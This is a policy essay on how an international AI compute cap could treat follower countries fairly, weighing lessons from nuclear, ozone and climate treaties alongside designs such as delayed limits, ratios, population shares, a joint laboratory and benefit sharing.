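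India tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998, but its public position hardly changed. In *Regarding Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) Review Conference*, a statement to parliament in 2000, the minister Panja still insisted that non-proliferation had to rest on equality and non-discrimination.

The NPT has 191 parties. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that the treaty generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear states. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty may deserve only part of the credit, since bombs are expensive and American alliances gave countries such as Germany and Japan less reason to want their own.

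Since then, the main dispute has been over Article VI. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,000, mostly because of agreements between Washington and Moscow and the end of the Cold War. All five recognized nuclear states still have nuclear weapons. The treaty required a majority vote after 25 years on how long to extend it, which gave the other members one good chance to demand more, but in 1995 the members extended it indefinitely.

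The non-nuclear states have had less leverage since then. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the five nuclear states worked together at this year's conference to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists the language that negotiators weakened or removed, including the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not mean the five can keep their weapons indefinitely. The conference ended without agreement, as the previous two had, although the most important obstacle was a sentence about Iran. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the Iran war and the nuclear states' reluctance to talk seriously about disarmament.

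Latecomers who meet their obligations in return for a promise with no deadline have few ways to enforce that promise. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said at a press conference that the five nuclear states recognized by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were wrong to assume that others would keep their obligations if the five did not. So far, though, almost all of the others have stayed in the treaty.

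A uniform compute cap would be stricter on leaders than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is. An AI treaty modeled on the NPT would let the United States and China train models of any size and forbid everyone else from doing so.

AI would also be harder to contain than nuclear weapons. A state that wants a bomb must first make enriched uranium or plutonium, usually in large plants that inspectors have a chance of finding. A thief who copies a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. Nuclear weapons have no customers, and inspectors can check whether fuel from a power reactor has gone missing, but checking what people do with an AI model is much harder.

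### Ozone and the ten-year delay

In the 1980s many refrigerators and aerosol cans contained chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy the ozone layer that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Rich countries made and used most of these chemicals. The original Montreal Protocol required them to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Article 5 let a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year take each step ten years later.

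China and India had about 1.9 billion people between them, so at 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person they could have used 570,000 tonnes a year, more than half of world production at the time. Both stayed out at first because they did not want to pay to replace chemicals when other countries had done most of the damage. At a 1990 meeting in London, the parties agreed to phase out CFCs completely and to set up a fund for developing countries' extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

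The fund began with $160 million for three years, with another $80 million to be added if China and India joined. Rich countries had paid in more than $4 billion by the end of 2019, and in 2023 the parties set a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026. Developed and developing countries each hold seven seats on the fund's 14-member executive committee. When the members cannot agree, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group.

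The London amendments also state that developing countries' ability to comply depends on receiving money and technology. A country that does not receive them can report this, and the parties must consider what to do before they treat it as a violator. Latecomers under the NPT have no such protection if the nuclear states neglect Article VI.

The parties can also tighten the schedule for chemicals the protocol already covers, again with a majority of each group, and the change binds everyone without new ratification. They have done this several times. Rich countries stopped almost all CFC use by 1996, and developing countries did so by 2010.

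The world has phased out roughly 99 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the Montreal Protocol controls, and Finke notes that no state has withdrawn. But there were violations. Russia missed the 1996 deadline and closed its factories later with foreign money. Smugglers brought CFCs from countries that still made them to buyers in the United States and Europe. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC were rising again. Researchers used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there cracked down.

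Cheap substitutes may explain more of this success than the delay and the fund do. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and could expect to profit from selling replacements. The replacements cost less than many people had feared. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, which made staying out costly. But China and India had faced those trade rules before 1990 and joined only after the parties created the fund, so the money probably mattered to them.

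A frontier AI model has no comparable substitute, although smaller models can do many of the same jobs. The world could also tolerate ten more years of CFC use in poor countries because ozone damage builds up slowly. Ten years is a very long delay in AI, since the transformer didn't exist ten years ago, and a single training run during that delay might cause the catastrophe that a cap is meant to prevent. CFC smugglers had to ship every kilogram, but a developer with a looser limit could send copies of a finished model around the world in a day. Training runs also leave no trace in the air that a distant monitoring station could detect.

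Payments to followers under a compute cap would probably also have to be larger than the ozone fund's. At $2 an hour per chip, the fund's current three-year budget would cover renting about 18,000 H100s for that period, less than a thousandth of the world's frontier AI chips.

In 1985, two years before the Montreal Protocol, governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to study the ozone layer but not to cut the chemicals that deplete it. Finke thinks AI is moving too fast for that order, so he would impose limits first and settle the conditions for relaxing them later.

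### Climate targets and the exemption for developing countries

In 1995, governments agreed that the next climate treaty would add no new commitments for developing countries, since rich ones had caused most past emissions. That treaty, the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997, required industrialized countries to reduce their combined emissions to at least 5 percent below 1990 levels in the years 2008 to 2012, with a separate target for each country. Developing countries had no targets and could sell credits from projects that reduced emissions, and China earned the most credits.

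In July 1997, before the Kyoto Protocol was adopted, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against signing any climate treaty that set new limits for rich countries unless developing countries accepted specific commitments for the same period. The resolution also opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy. It was not binding, but ratifying a treaty takes two-thirds of the senators present. President Bill Clinton's administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

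The vote does not prove that American senators will never accept easier terms for latecomers. In 1988 the Senate approved the Montreal Protocol, including its ten-year delay, by 83 to 0. That delay had an end date, unlike Kyoto's exemption. The economics also differed, since American chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, while coal and oil producers expected to lose from limits on carbon. Some senators may have objected mainly to the exemption and others to the cost, but we can't tell from the result because they voted on both at once.

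Most countries that remained bound by their Kyoto targets met them, helped by the collapse of Soviet-era industry and the 2008 financial crisis. Canada was far above its target and withdrew. World emissions kept rising, largely because of growth in countries without targets, including China, which overtook the United States as the largest emitter in the mid-2000s. Kyoto had no automatic way to move a country out of the exempt group as it grew richer. South Korea and Singapore had no targets, though both were richer than Ukraine and Bulgaria, which did.

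The Paris Agreement of 2015 instead lets every country set its own climate target. Governments must submit a new target every five years and report on their progress, but they have no legal duty to meet their targets. In the last hours of the talks, American negotiators insisted on replacing "shall" with "should" in a sentence about rich countries' targets, because a binding duty might have required the Senate's approval.

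Nearly every country accepted these terms, but compliance has been poor, even on the duty to report. By Finke's count, 57 of the 194 parties had submitted their new plans by September 2025, seven months after the deadline. The United States has withdrawn, rejoined and withdrawn again.

Limits that countries set for themselves can help the climate because every tonne of carbon dioxide a country avoids reduces warming slightly. They would help less with AI if the danger comes from the largest training runs, since the world would then be about as safe as the loosest national limit allows. If 189 governments set their limits at 10^25 FLOP and one set its limit at 10^28, companies would have a strong reason to train there.

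Exempting latecomers from compute caps would have the same weakness as Kyoto's exemptions, because companies could move the restricted activity to exempt countries. Factories took years to move to countries without emission targets, but a company that could rent enough chips in an exempt country could start a training run there within weeks. Kyoto also took more than seven years to enter into force, which is longer than the four years since ChatGPT's release.

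Commercially, a compute cap would resemble the Kyoto Protocol more than the Montreal Protocol. It would restrict an industry that the American government wants to keep ahead of China's, and companies that had to give up their largest training runs would have no substitute to sell.

### Treaties without a test for ending

Finke's July 2026 survey of the naval, nuclear, ozone and Paris agreements and other arms treaties found that none has criteria for deciding that the danger has passed and the whole agreement can end. Some have expiry dates, and most have rules for one state's withdrawal. A few details in the survey are wrong, such as the notice for leaving the NPT, which it gives as six months when the treaty requires three. But the texts of the naval and nuclear treaties support the main finding.

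The lack of a test for when to lift restrictions does little harm when the danger is permanent, as it is with biological weapons and CFCs. But many supporters of a compute cap describe it as temporary, to last until researchers know how to control stronger models. A state held behind the leaders would want to know what counts as success and who decides. Without agreement on both, the leaders could always ask for more caution.

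Finke warns that people who benefit from a limit might spend money to keep it in force after AI development had become safe. A company that sold the best model from before the cap could be in that position. Finke also notes that if a cap ended only once a particular country had joined a global AI project, that country could prolong the cap by staying out.

General treaty law would not help a follower much. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, a treaty ends according to its own terms or when all the parties consent. If a cap had no termination clause, a single leader could keep it in force by withholding consent. A follower might be able to leave alone, but under the MIRI draft it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters. The naval treaty made it easy for one state to end the limits for everyone. Japan's notice freed Japan from the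 limits, but it also released the United States, which could afford to build many more ships.

Finke proposes that a cap last five years, while a new organization works out the conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on them within the five years, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. Finke admits that nobody yet knows how to specify such conditions well. A fixed end date is also risky, because developers who expected the cap to lapse could spend its last months preparing much larger training runs.

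An expiry date would give followers some of the bargaining power that the NPT's non-nuclear members gave up in 1995. If a cap lapses unless followers agree to renew it, the leaders have to offer them something every few years, whereas followers have to persuade the leaders to end a cap that continues by default.

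## Could followers be given higher or later limits?

A treaty could also give followers a differentiated allowance, through a higher limit, a later one, or a larger share of the world's training.

The general principle already has support. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2025 and led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, recommends that each country's duties depend on its level of development, technical capacity and ability to govern. It cites UN climate and World Trade Organization agreements as precedents, but doesn't translate the principle into FLOP limits.

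Drafts that contain numbers tend to vary the rules by the size of a training run. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) collects thresholds from other proposals, which range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP and do not depend on nationality. Other plans distinguish between countries in the leaders' favor. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarizes one by Belfield, which combines a chip agreement modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with a US-led project among allies to build frontier AI.

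Six designs could give followers more room. The joint facility comes from published AI proposals, and the freeze partly resembles a measure in one such proposal. The other four are adapted from other fields.

| Design | Origin | What leaders may do | What followers may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Ozone treaty | Train up to the cap from the first day | Train above the cap until a set date |
| Freeze with catch-up | Partly a 2026 AI plan | Keep their models but train nothing stronger | Train until they reach the leaders' level |
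| Convergence | Climate policy | Start with most of the world's training and lose some each year | Gain share each year until a common formula applies |
| Fixed ratio | Naval arms control | Train a set multiple of what followers train | Train a set fraction of what leaders train |
| Population shares | Climate ethics | Train in proportion to their population | Train in proportion to their population |
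| Joint facility | AI proposals since 2023 | Exceed the cap only in a shared laboratory | Take part in that laboratory |

### Later limits

Suppose a cap of 10^25 FLOP applied to American companies immediately and to everyone else after three years. A Chinese company with 100,000 H100s, less than a tenth of the chips that Epoch AI attributes to China, could finish a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in under five months. It would then have matched the leader's old model in the earlier example, with more than two years left to train larger models. A developer with 5,000 chips would need almost eight years for the same run, so a delay that is dangerously long for the larger company would barely help the smaller one.

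A freeze with catch-up prevents the Chinese company from overshooting, because followers may train only up to the leaders' present level. That ceiling would have to fall as methods improve, or a follower could pass the leader with a run of the permitted size. If methods improve threefold a year, the ceiling would have to fall from 5 × 10^26 FLOP to 1.7 × 10^26 after one year and 5.6 × 10^25 after two. This would not shut out a small developer that learned the new methods, since it could complete a run at the two-year level in ten and a half months with 5,000 chips.

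In the economic model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that stops. At first, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, but it has less left to learn from the leader as the gap closes. Gan chose the model's inputs for illustration. A country that is years behind would need much longer.

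The closest published plan is *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project calls Plan A. It would delay superintelligence until 2040 and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. According to Gan's summary, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040.

Followers in Plan A would benefit mainly from information, because all AI research would become public. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, adds that this includes the architectures and training methods used at frontier training centers. Data centers that serve customers would stay private. Publication would remove the advantage leaders get from secret methods, which raising followers' FLOP limits would not do.

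A freeze also needs a rule for when it ends. If it lasted until all followers had caught up, leaders would have to wait for the slowest, and a country like Kenya may never want to spend its money on a frontier model. With a fixed end date, followers that hadn't caught up by then would start falling further behind again.

Convergence spreads the change over several years. It is modeled on a 1990s climate proposal called contraction and convergence, under which countries start from their actual emissions and move toward equal emissions per person. Leaders would find the first years easy to accept because they would keep most of what they have. Followers would have to wait for their gains, and a leader could withdraw shortly before the largest gains arrived.

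### Ratios and population shares

A fixed ratio would apply the Washington Naval Treaty's 5:5:3 formula to FLOP. If American runs could reach 10^25 FLOP and Chinese runs three-fifths of that, Chinese developers would need about five and a half months of threefold annual progress to make up the difference. That handicap is modest and close to the present gap between the two countries, but it would be permanent and written into a public treaty. Japan's experience suggests how opponents in Beijing would use it. A ratio could also favor followers by giving the Americans the three-fifths limit, though it's hard to imagine the Senate approving that.

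Ratios also become outdated quickly. Negotiators who set them in 2026 would probably give India very little, and a gigawatt data center in Gujarat could make that share far too low within a few years.

Population shares require no such judgment about each country's strength, since they can be set mostly from census data. But many countries could not use their shares. A state with two million people and no AI developer could in practice only sell its allowance or lend it to somebody with chips.

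### One shared facility

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes keeping the same limit for every country and letting all countries join the one organization that may exceed it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) The paper suggests a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, and member states would make cloud companies block larger training runs outside the consortium.

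The consortium would first try to build provably safe models about as capable as GPT-4, and would move on to stronger models only if it succeeded. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral site such as Singapore, or possibly a network of fewer than ten laboratories. They also mention a "compute bank" that outsiders could use remotely under monitoring.

Countries that joined as equal members would still not have equal access to the research. Hausenloy and colleagues expect inclusion to conflict with security, so they want broad participation in the ban but would limit who takes part in the most advanced research. Managers would choose scientists for expertise, security and freedom from conflicts of interest, with as much international representation as possible. They would also check research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries.

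The rules for staff would especially hurt followers. Scientists would sign non-disclosure agreements, with prison as a possible penalty for breaking them, and could not work on similar AI projects after leaving. A Nigerian engineer who spent five years there could not use the experience to start a laboratory in Lagos. Nigeria might receive medicines or other products of the research, but it would be no less dependent on people elsewhere to make the next model.

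The consortium would also have a conflict of interest. Under *Taking control* (2023), a related plan, it would both enforce the global cap and be exempt from it. Its managers would have reasons to judge every rival's project dangerous and their own safe.

Scholefield and colleagues describe a design by Bilge with a firmer boundary. Only a joint laboratory could train models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody, including the laboratory, could exceed 2.5 × 10^25. Followers would then know the most compute the laboratory could use to train a model. But they would face a very low limit at home, since 10^23 FLOP is about a hundredth of what Mistral probably used for Large 4.

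### Dividing 10^27 FLOP a year

The choice of formula can greatly change each country's share. Suppose a treaty allows the world 10^27 FLOP of training a year, so that one percent of the total is enough for one run of 10^25 FLOP. Suppose also that the United States has been using 70 percent, China 20 percent and everyone else 10 percent. Their shares of world population are about 4, 17 and 79 percent. The table shifts the basis for allocation from past use to population in five equal steps. Each number is both a percentage of the total and the number of such runs it would allow a year.

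| Year | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (past use) | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| 1 | 56.8 | 19.4 | 23.8 |
| 2 | 43.6 | 18.8 | 37.6 |
| 3 | 30.4 | 18.2 | 51.4 |
| 4 | 17.2 | 17.6 | 65.2 |
| 5 (population) | 4 | 17 | 79 |

China's allowance shrinks slightly but still passes that of the United States in the fourth year. An American president who meant to leave the treaty would probably do so before then. The rest of the world gains almost everything the United States loses, and India alone would end up with about 18 runs a year.

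The starting shares are invented, but they resemble estimates of who has the hardware. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. The AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had 75 percent of AI computing power in 2024, China 15 percent and others 10 percent. These figures describe chips, and countries may divide their chips differently between training models and serving customers.

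Negotiators would fight over the baseline. By Epoch AI's count, China has only about one frontier chip in 18. If its share of training matched its share of chips, China would start with 5.5 percent of the total, and a population formula would triple its allowance instead of trimming it. Allocating by past use also rewards whoever trained the most before the cut-off, so announcing the date in advance would start a rush to train more.

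The total in this example is very tight. The world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips could use up the year's allowance in about 34 hours if they all worked like H100s at 40 percent of their rated speed. By year five, a company with 100,000 H100s could use the entire American share in 12 days. The rest of the world would need about 63,000 H100s running all year to use its 79 runs, which would cost roughly $1.1 billion at $2 per chip-hour. Europe, India and the Gulf states together could find that many chips. Most other countries would have trouble finding enough experienced developers.

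### Yearly totals and limits per run

A yearly total limits how much training each country does, but it can't replace a limit per run, because the United States could put its starting share into a single run of 7 × 10^26 FLOP. A limit per run caps the size of any one model, but the country with the most chips could still do most of the training if there were no yearly total.

A treaty that limited both the size of each run and total compute could give followers higher totals without letting anyone build a more dangerous model. Everyone would face the same limit of 10^25 FLOP per run, and the world could complete at most 100 full-size runs a year, whoever did them. Moving runs from Texas to Bangalore would give Indian developers more attempts and experience but would not raise the maximum size or number of models. Those developers would still have to wait for better methods before a run at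 the limit could match an American model from before the cap.

Totals are also harder to check. Inspectors can enforce a limit per run by concentrating on sites that could exceed it, but a total requires them to add up every run. A developer could divide 10^27 FLOP into 100,000 experiments of 10^22 each, a size that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. Under either rule, inspectors must count all the training a model has received. Otherwise a developer could train a model with 10^25 FLOP this month and train the same model with another 10^25 the next.

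### What leaders would say

American officials and companies would object that a looser limit helps China overtake them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says it is essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments such as China's. A looser limit would let China legally speed up while others slowed down, which Dodge and Hochberg fear it would do in secret (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026).

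Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to a slower pace that keeps it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress if China refuses a mutual deal. If both governments treat first place as essential, no higher or later limit for the follower can satisfy both. A common ceiling might, if both can accept a tie.

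Whether a leader would accept a tie depends on what it expects from a race. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models the decision to join a treaty as a game. Even a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning may prefer an equal agreement if it fears catastrophe enough and doesn't value victory too highly.

A concession to followers could change whether the leader signs a treaty. In a hypothetical example, an equal treaty is worth 1 to the leader, winning a race is worth 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe is worth zero. If a race has a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, and the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning otherwise, racing is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.96, so the leader signs. If the treaty also lets followers catch up and is worth only 0.9 to the leader, the leader races. At a 30 percent chance of catastrophe, racing is worth 0.84,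 so the leader signs either treaty.

The same analysis suggests that the laggard could offer concessions to a reluctant leader. This is awkward for the equity argument, under which the leader should make the concessions. A leader with good alternatives can demand concessions for joining even if, in fairness, it owes them. Followers improve their position by making the race look less winnable, for example by catching up before the talks.

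Gan identifies another problem with equality: it leaves less time to respond to cheating. In the model, each side needs enough warning to restart its own program if the other secretly breaks a pause. Installed compute keeps doubling every six months, so a secret advance gets faster every month. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.74 after two years. Cooperation stops being worth its monitoring costs once that time drops below 6.89 months, in month 18.9.

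A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, even if it started just as far behind. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. On the same assumptions about costs and benefits, its catch-up time would be too short from the first day. So a treaty that gave followers more chips would also need better inspection. Gan finds that halving the cost of monitoring in the original example would keep cooperation going until month 31.8.

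The numbers are illustrative, but the mechanism is plausible. There is also reason to be more optimistic about agreements between equals, because a leader that can no longer expect to win has more to gain from a deal. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their first limits for strategic missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers.

Inspection alone won't sustain such a deal. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that monitoring can show whether a state broke its obligations but not why it should keep accepting them as relative power changes. Convergence and catch-up plans change relative power on purpose, so they must give the leader a reason not only to sign but also to stay in the fourth year.

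### More developers near the ceiling

The more developers hold models at the ceiling, the more likely it is that something goes wrong at one of them. If each has an independent 2 percent chance a year of losing its weights to thieves, the chance that at least one does is about 6 percent a year with three developers and about 45 percent with thirty, roughly the number in Plan A. Good security could lower the risk for each developer, but new developers are unlikely to start with better security than old ones.

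Gan models the danger of using an AI system at a given level separately from the danger of training a stronger one that nobody has seen before. Followers that repeat what leaders have already done would mostly add the danger from use. If they learn the leader's recipe and safety methods, their training should produce fewer surprises. A follower that reaches the same level by its own route could still get a system that behaves very differently from the leader's.

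Large stocks of chips matter too. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that compute in Plan A would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040 while software progress was on hold. If the deal collapsed, that hardware would make the resulting race much faster. Kokotajlo proposes making the growth reversible. Each side could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centers, or the Americans could build theirs in Mongolia and the Chinese theirs in Canada, where a rival could destroy them without starting a world war, though the host countries might object.

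However, one company or state is less likely to dominate everyone else when there are several comparable developers, which is one of Kokotajlo's reasons for spreading AI widely. A government could reasonably want three developers or thirty, depending on whether it fears accidents or domination more.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* contains the same tension. It calls for duties that differ between countries, but it also warns of a "barrel effect", in which a gap in one country's rules puts everyone at risk. The two ideas are compatible if countries have different duties to pay, report and share, but the same safety limit.

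### Who counts as a follower?

Any looser rule for followers needs a test for who counts as one, and China's status would depend on the test. Its best models trail the American ones by months, which makes it look like a second leader, but its share of frontier chips and its income per person make it look like a follower. Chinese officials could call China a follower when negotiating limits and a leader when negotiating seats on a council.

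The Montreal Protocol used a numerical test, consumption per person. In the allocation example, the world average is about 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP of training per person a year. China, with 20 percent of the total, is just above average at 1.4 × 10^17, and the United States uses about 14 times as much per person as China. If the average were the dividing line, China's status as a follower would depend on small disputes over the data.

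The test would also give strange results for small countries. One run of 10^25 FLOP would put France at about 1.5 × 10^17 per person, slightly above China, even though France would have done a twentieth as much training as China. India could do more than ten such runs and stay below the line. A test based on income would treat the United Arab Emirates as a leader, which reflects its ability to pay but not the capability of its models.

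A treaty could classify developers instead of countries. For example, any developer whose best model took less than 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train could have a larger yearly compute total, which it would lose automatically once it passed that mark. This would cover Mistral, many Chinese companies and small American ones, so nobody would have to declare China a developing country. A leading company could abuse the rule by setting up a new firm with no record, so inspectors would have to check who owns a developer and where its methods and staff came from.

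Beijing might prefer limits set by developer too. The Yuyuantantian post asked for equal rules, and these limits could be worded identically for every country while still helping China. American senators rejected the Kyoto Protocol's exemption for developing countries, and they would probably also resist an allowance that mainly helped Chinese companies, whatever it was called.

### Stricter rules for the leaders' old models

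A treaty could instead narrow the gap by taking away some of what the leaders already have. Miotti's draft comes closest to this, because it does not exempt existing models above 10^24 FLOP. It would also have governments test emergency plans, which could include cutting off online access to a dangerous model, and the same procedure would work for retiring an old one.

A retirement threshold of 10^24 FLOP would also remove followers' models, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2.5 and almost certainly Large 4. A threshold of 5 × 10^25 would remove Grok 4 and probably GPT-5 while leaving those three in use. Open weights make the effect more uneven, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. Since China publishes many of the best open models, American negotiators would see retirement as a rule that only their side could fully obey.

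For anyone worried about danger, retiring powerful models has an advantage over giving followers a higher limit, because it reduces the number of such models. But leaders would lose present income as well as a future advantage, and users in follower countries would lose the services those models provide.

The retirement date determines how much everyone gives up. In the earlier example, if a treaty retired the old model on the first day, the best legal replacement would have one-fiftieth of the old model's effective compute. If retirement came after 18 months, a new run at the cap would have about a tenth. If it came after 3.6 years, the replacement would be as good and users would lose nothing, but followers would have caught up by then anyway.

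A treaty could also let leaders keep running old models but forbid using them for AI research. This would keep leaders from turning an old lead into faster progress on new methods, and customers would notice little change. Enforcement would be difficult because the same model can write code for a bank and for a training experiment, so inspectors would need to see what employees ask it to do.

Checking that a company had retired a model would also be intrusive. Scher and colleagues designed their draft around training partly because controls on running models would require more invasive measures. The weights of a trillion-parameter model fit on one large hard drive, and a company that kept a secret copy could break the rule without months of training, as long as it had enough chips to run the model.

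## Could shared benefits make up for staying behind?

A treaty could also keep the same limits for everyone and compensate followers for accepting them, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did by offering civilian nuclear technology and the Montreal Protocol did by offering money. For a country like Kenya, cheap AI services and a reliable supply of chips might be worth more than the right to train enormous models. China has nearly caught up with the frontier, so it would ask for much more, including things that money may not buy.

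### Resources, access and money

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), distinguishes three things that leaders could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the money made from AI.

Shared resources such as chips, cloud computing, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods would help a follower make more and better models of its own below the cap. Governments could pool computing power, much as European states pool money for particle physics at CERN, or pay part of a developer's cloud bill. But each resource is of little use without the others. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there, so a training program that created no local jobs could supply engineers to the leaders instead.

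Access means using a model that someone else trained, whether through an app, by downloading the weights, or through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. A state under a cap would get good AI services without paying for the research. Price is one obstacle. In January 2025 ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere, at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Companies could charge less there, or rich governments could subsidize the service as they do vaccines. Neither would help the third of the world's people who have no reliable internet connection.

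Money is the most flexible benefit, since a government could spend it on electricity or clinics instead of AI. Leading states could tax AI profits and raise their aid budgets, or set up a global fund that owns shares in AI companies and pays out the dividends. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, companies would promise to give away part of any profits above a threshold, such as a set fraction of world output. Even a threshold of one percent would be more than $1 trillion a year, so a country that accepted a cap in return for windfall payments might never receive any.

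Leading states have spent little on sharing the benefits of AI so far. From January 2020 to September 2023, the US export bank approved nearly $8 million in financing for poorer countries to buy American AI technology. That is a bit more than half the cost of one 10^25 FLOP training run at $2 per chip-hour.

### What a promise must be worth

A follower gains by accepting a cap if R + pT is at least V. R is the value to the follower of the lower risk, T is the value of the promised benefits, p is the chance they arrive, and V is the value of trying to catch up instead.

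Suppose V is 100 points and R is 40. The promised benefits then have to make up the other 60 points, so T must be at least 60/p. If the follower sees a 50 percent chance that the benefits will arrive, they must be worth at least 120 points, which is more than the value of trying to catch up.

| Chance that the benefits arrive | Value they must have |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | 60 |
| 75 percent | 80 |
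| 50 percent | 120 |
| 25 percent | 240 |
| 10 percent | 600 |

These points are invented, and real values would differ greatly between countries. R counts only the safety that depends on the follower's own decision. If the United States and China obeyed a cap, Kenya would get most of the safety benefit without signing, so its R would be close to zero. Its V would also be small, because it has little chance of reaching the frontier. With V at 5 and R at zero, an offer worth 10 points would be enough at even odds. China has a large R because its refusal could prevent a cap, but its V is also large. Hajdari notes how little separates the best Chinese and American models, and doubts that a country in that position would agree to slow down.

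All five problems that Dennis and colleagues identify make the condition harder to meet. Benefit sharing may be redundant, because AI spreads through markets anyway. By early 2025, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded open models such as Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times. T should therefore include only what a country would not have received without the treaty. Sharing may also be intractable, because companies and governments must pay for something that is often against their interests. In 2023, only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7 percent of national income, which is a good reason for a follower to set p low.

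Sharing could also increase risk, through misuse or through competition among more developers, and that would reduce R. Leading states may hold back whatever matters most for their security, which would reduce p again. Finally, they could coerce a country by threatening to withdraw services it has come to rely on. The simple condition leaves out that loss. If the follower would lose 20 points from a broken promise, the benefits would have to be worth 140 rather than 120 at even odds.

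Dennis and colleagues expect benefit sharing to be most contentious when AI matters most strategically. A promise could therefore fail in the cases where it is worth the most. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, AI is only moderately important, the promised benefits are worth 20 points, and the leader delivers with 90 percent probability. In the other, AI transforms the economy, the benefits are worth 220 points, and the leader delivers with 20 percent probability. The promise is worth 18 points in the first future and 44 in the second, so its expected value is 31 points, which doesn't cover the missing 60. A follower that instead multiplied the average benefit, 120 points, by the average chance of delivery, 55 percent, would get 66 points and wrongly conclude that the promise was enough.

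### Security and status

The condition also assumes that benefits can replace whatever a follower gives up, which may not be true of security. If a Chinese general fears that a much stronger American model could break into China's military networks, a yearly payment from Washington does not remove that fear. A government with such an advantage could also stop paying without consequences.

Governments can still trade one security concession for another, as Japan did in the 1922 naval treaty. An AI treaty could offer inspections of American data centers, limits on the military use of old models, or shared defenses against cyberattacks. As a modest precedent, Dennis and colleagues cite the United States sharing its satellite-tracking data with other governments, including China's, so that they can avoid collisions.

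Lost status is harder to compensate because the payment can be an insult. A Chinese leader who accepted a subsidy for staying behind would be publicly admitting that the country had come second. Equal votes and inspection rights would probably do more for China's status than money. The MIRI draft would give China the same veto as the United States, which would be a substantial gain.

A negotiator who says that nothing could make up for a loss of national dignity may just be bargaining for larger benefits. The length of the arrangement also matters. A government that would refuse second place permanently might accept it for five years if the treaty had a fixed review date and the government had chips it could use if the review talks failed.

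### Chips in return for oversight

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes access to chips the main reward for joining. Each government would regulate training runs in its territory above about 10^26 FLOP, a threshold that would rise over time. An international agency would check these national systems and promote research, access and benefit sharing. Only states whose systems it certified could import advanced chips.

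Belfield's plan relies on AI chips having few suppliers. Many steps in making the chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each sensitive good on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between six and 59 manufacturers. Enforcement would begin with a serial number for every advanced chip and a central register, followed by records of each change of owner and random audits, and later perhaps controls built into the chips. Belfield admits that the system could take years or decades to build, and that it makes much less sense if better algorithms or training across many sites remove the need for large clusters.

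This would restrict a follower less than a flat ban because regulators could approve runs above the threshold. But Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training in a joint project, which would gradually absorb the other projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last, so China would be negotiating with an alliance that already controlled the chips and the strongest models.

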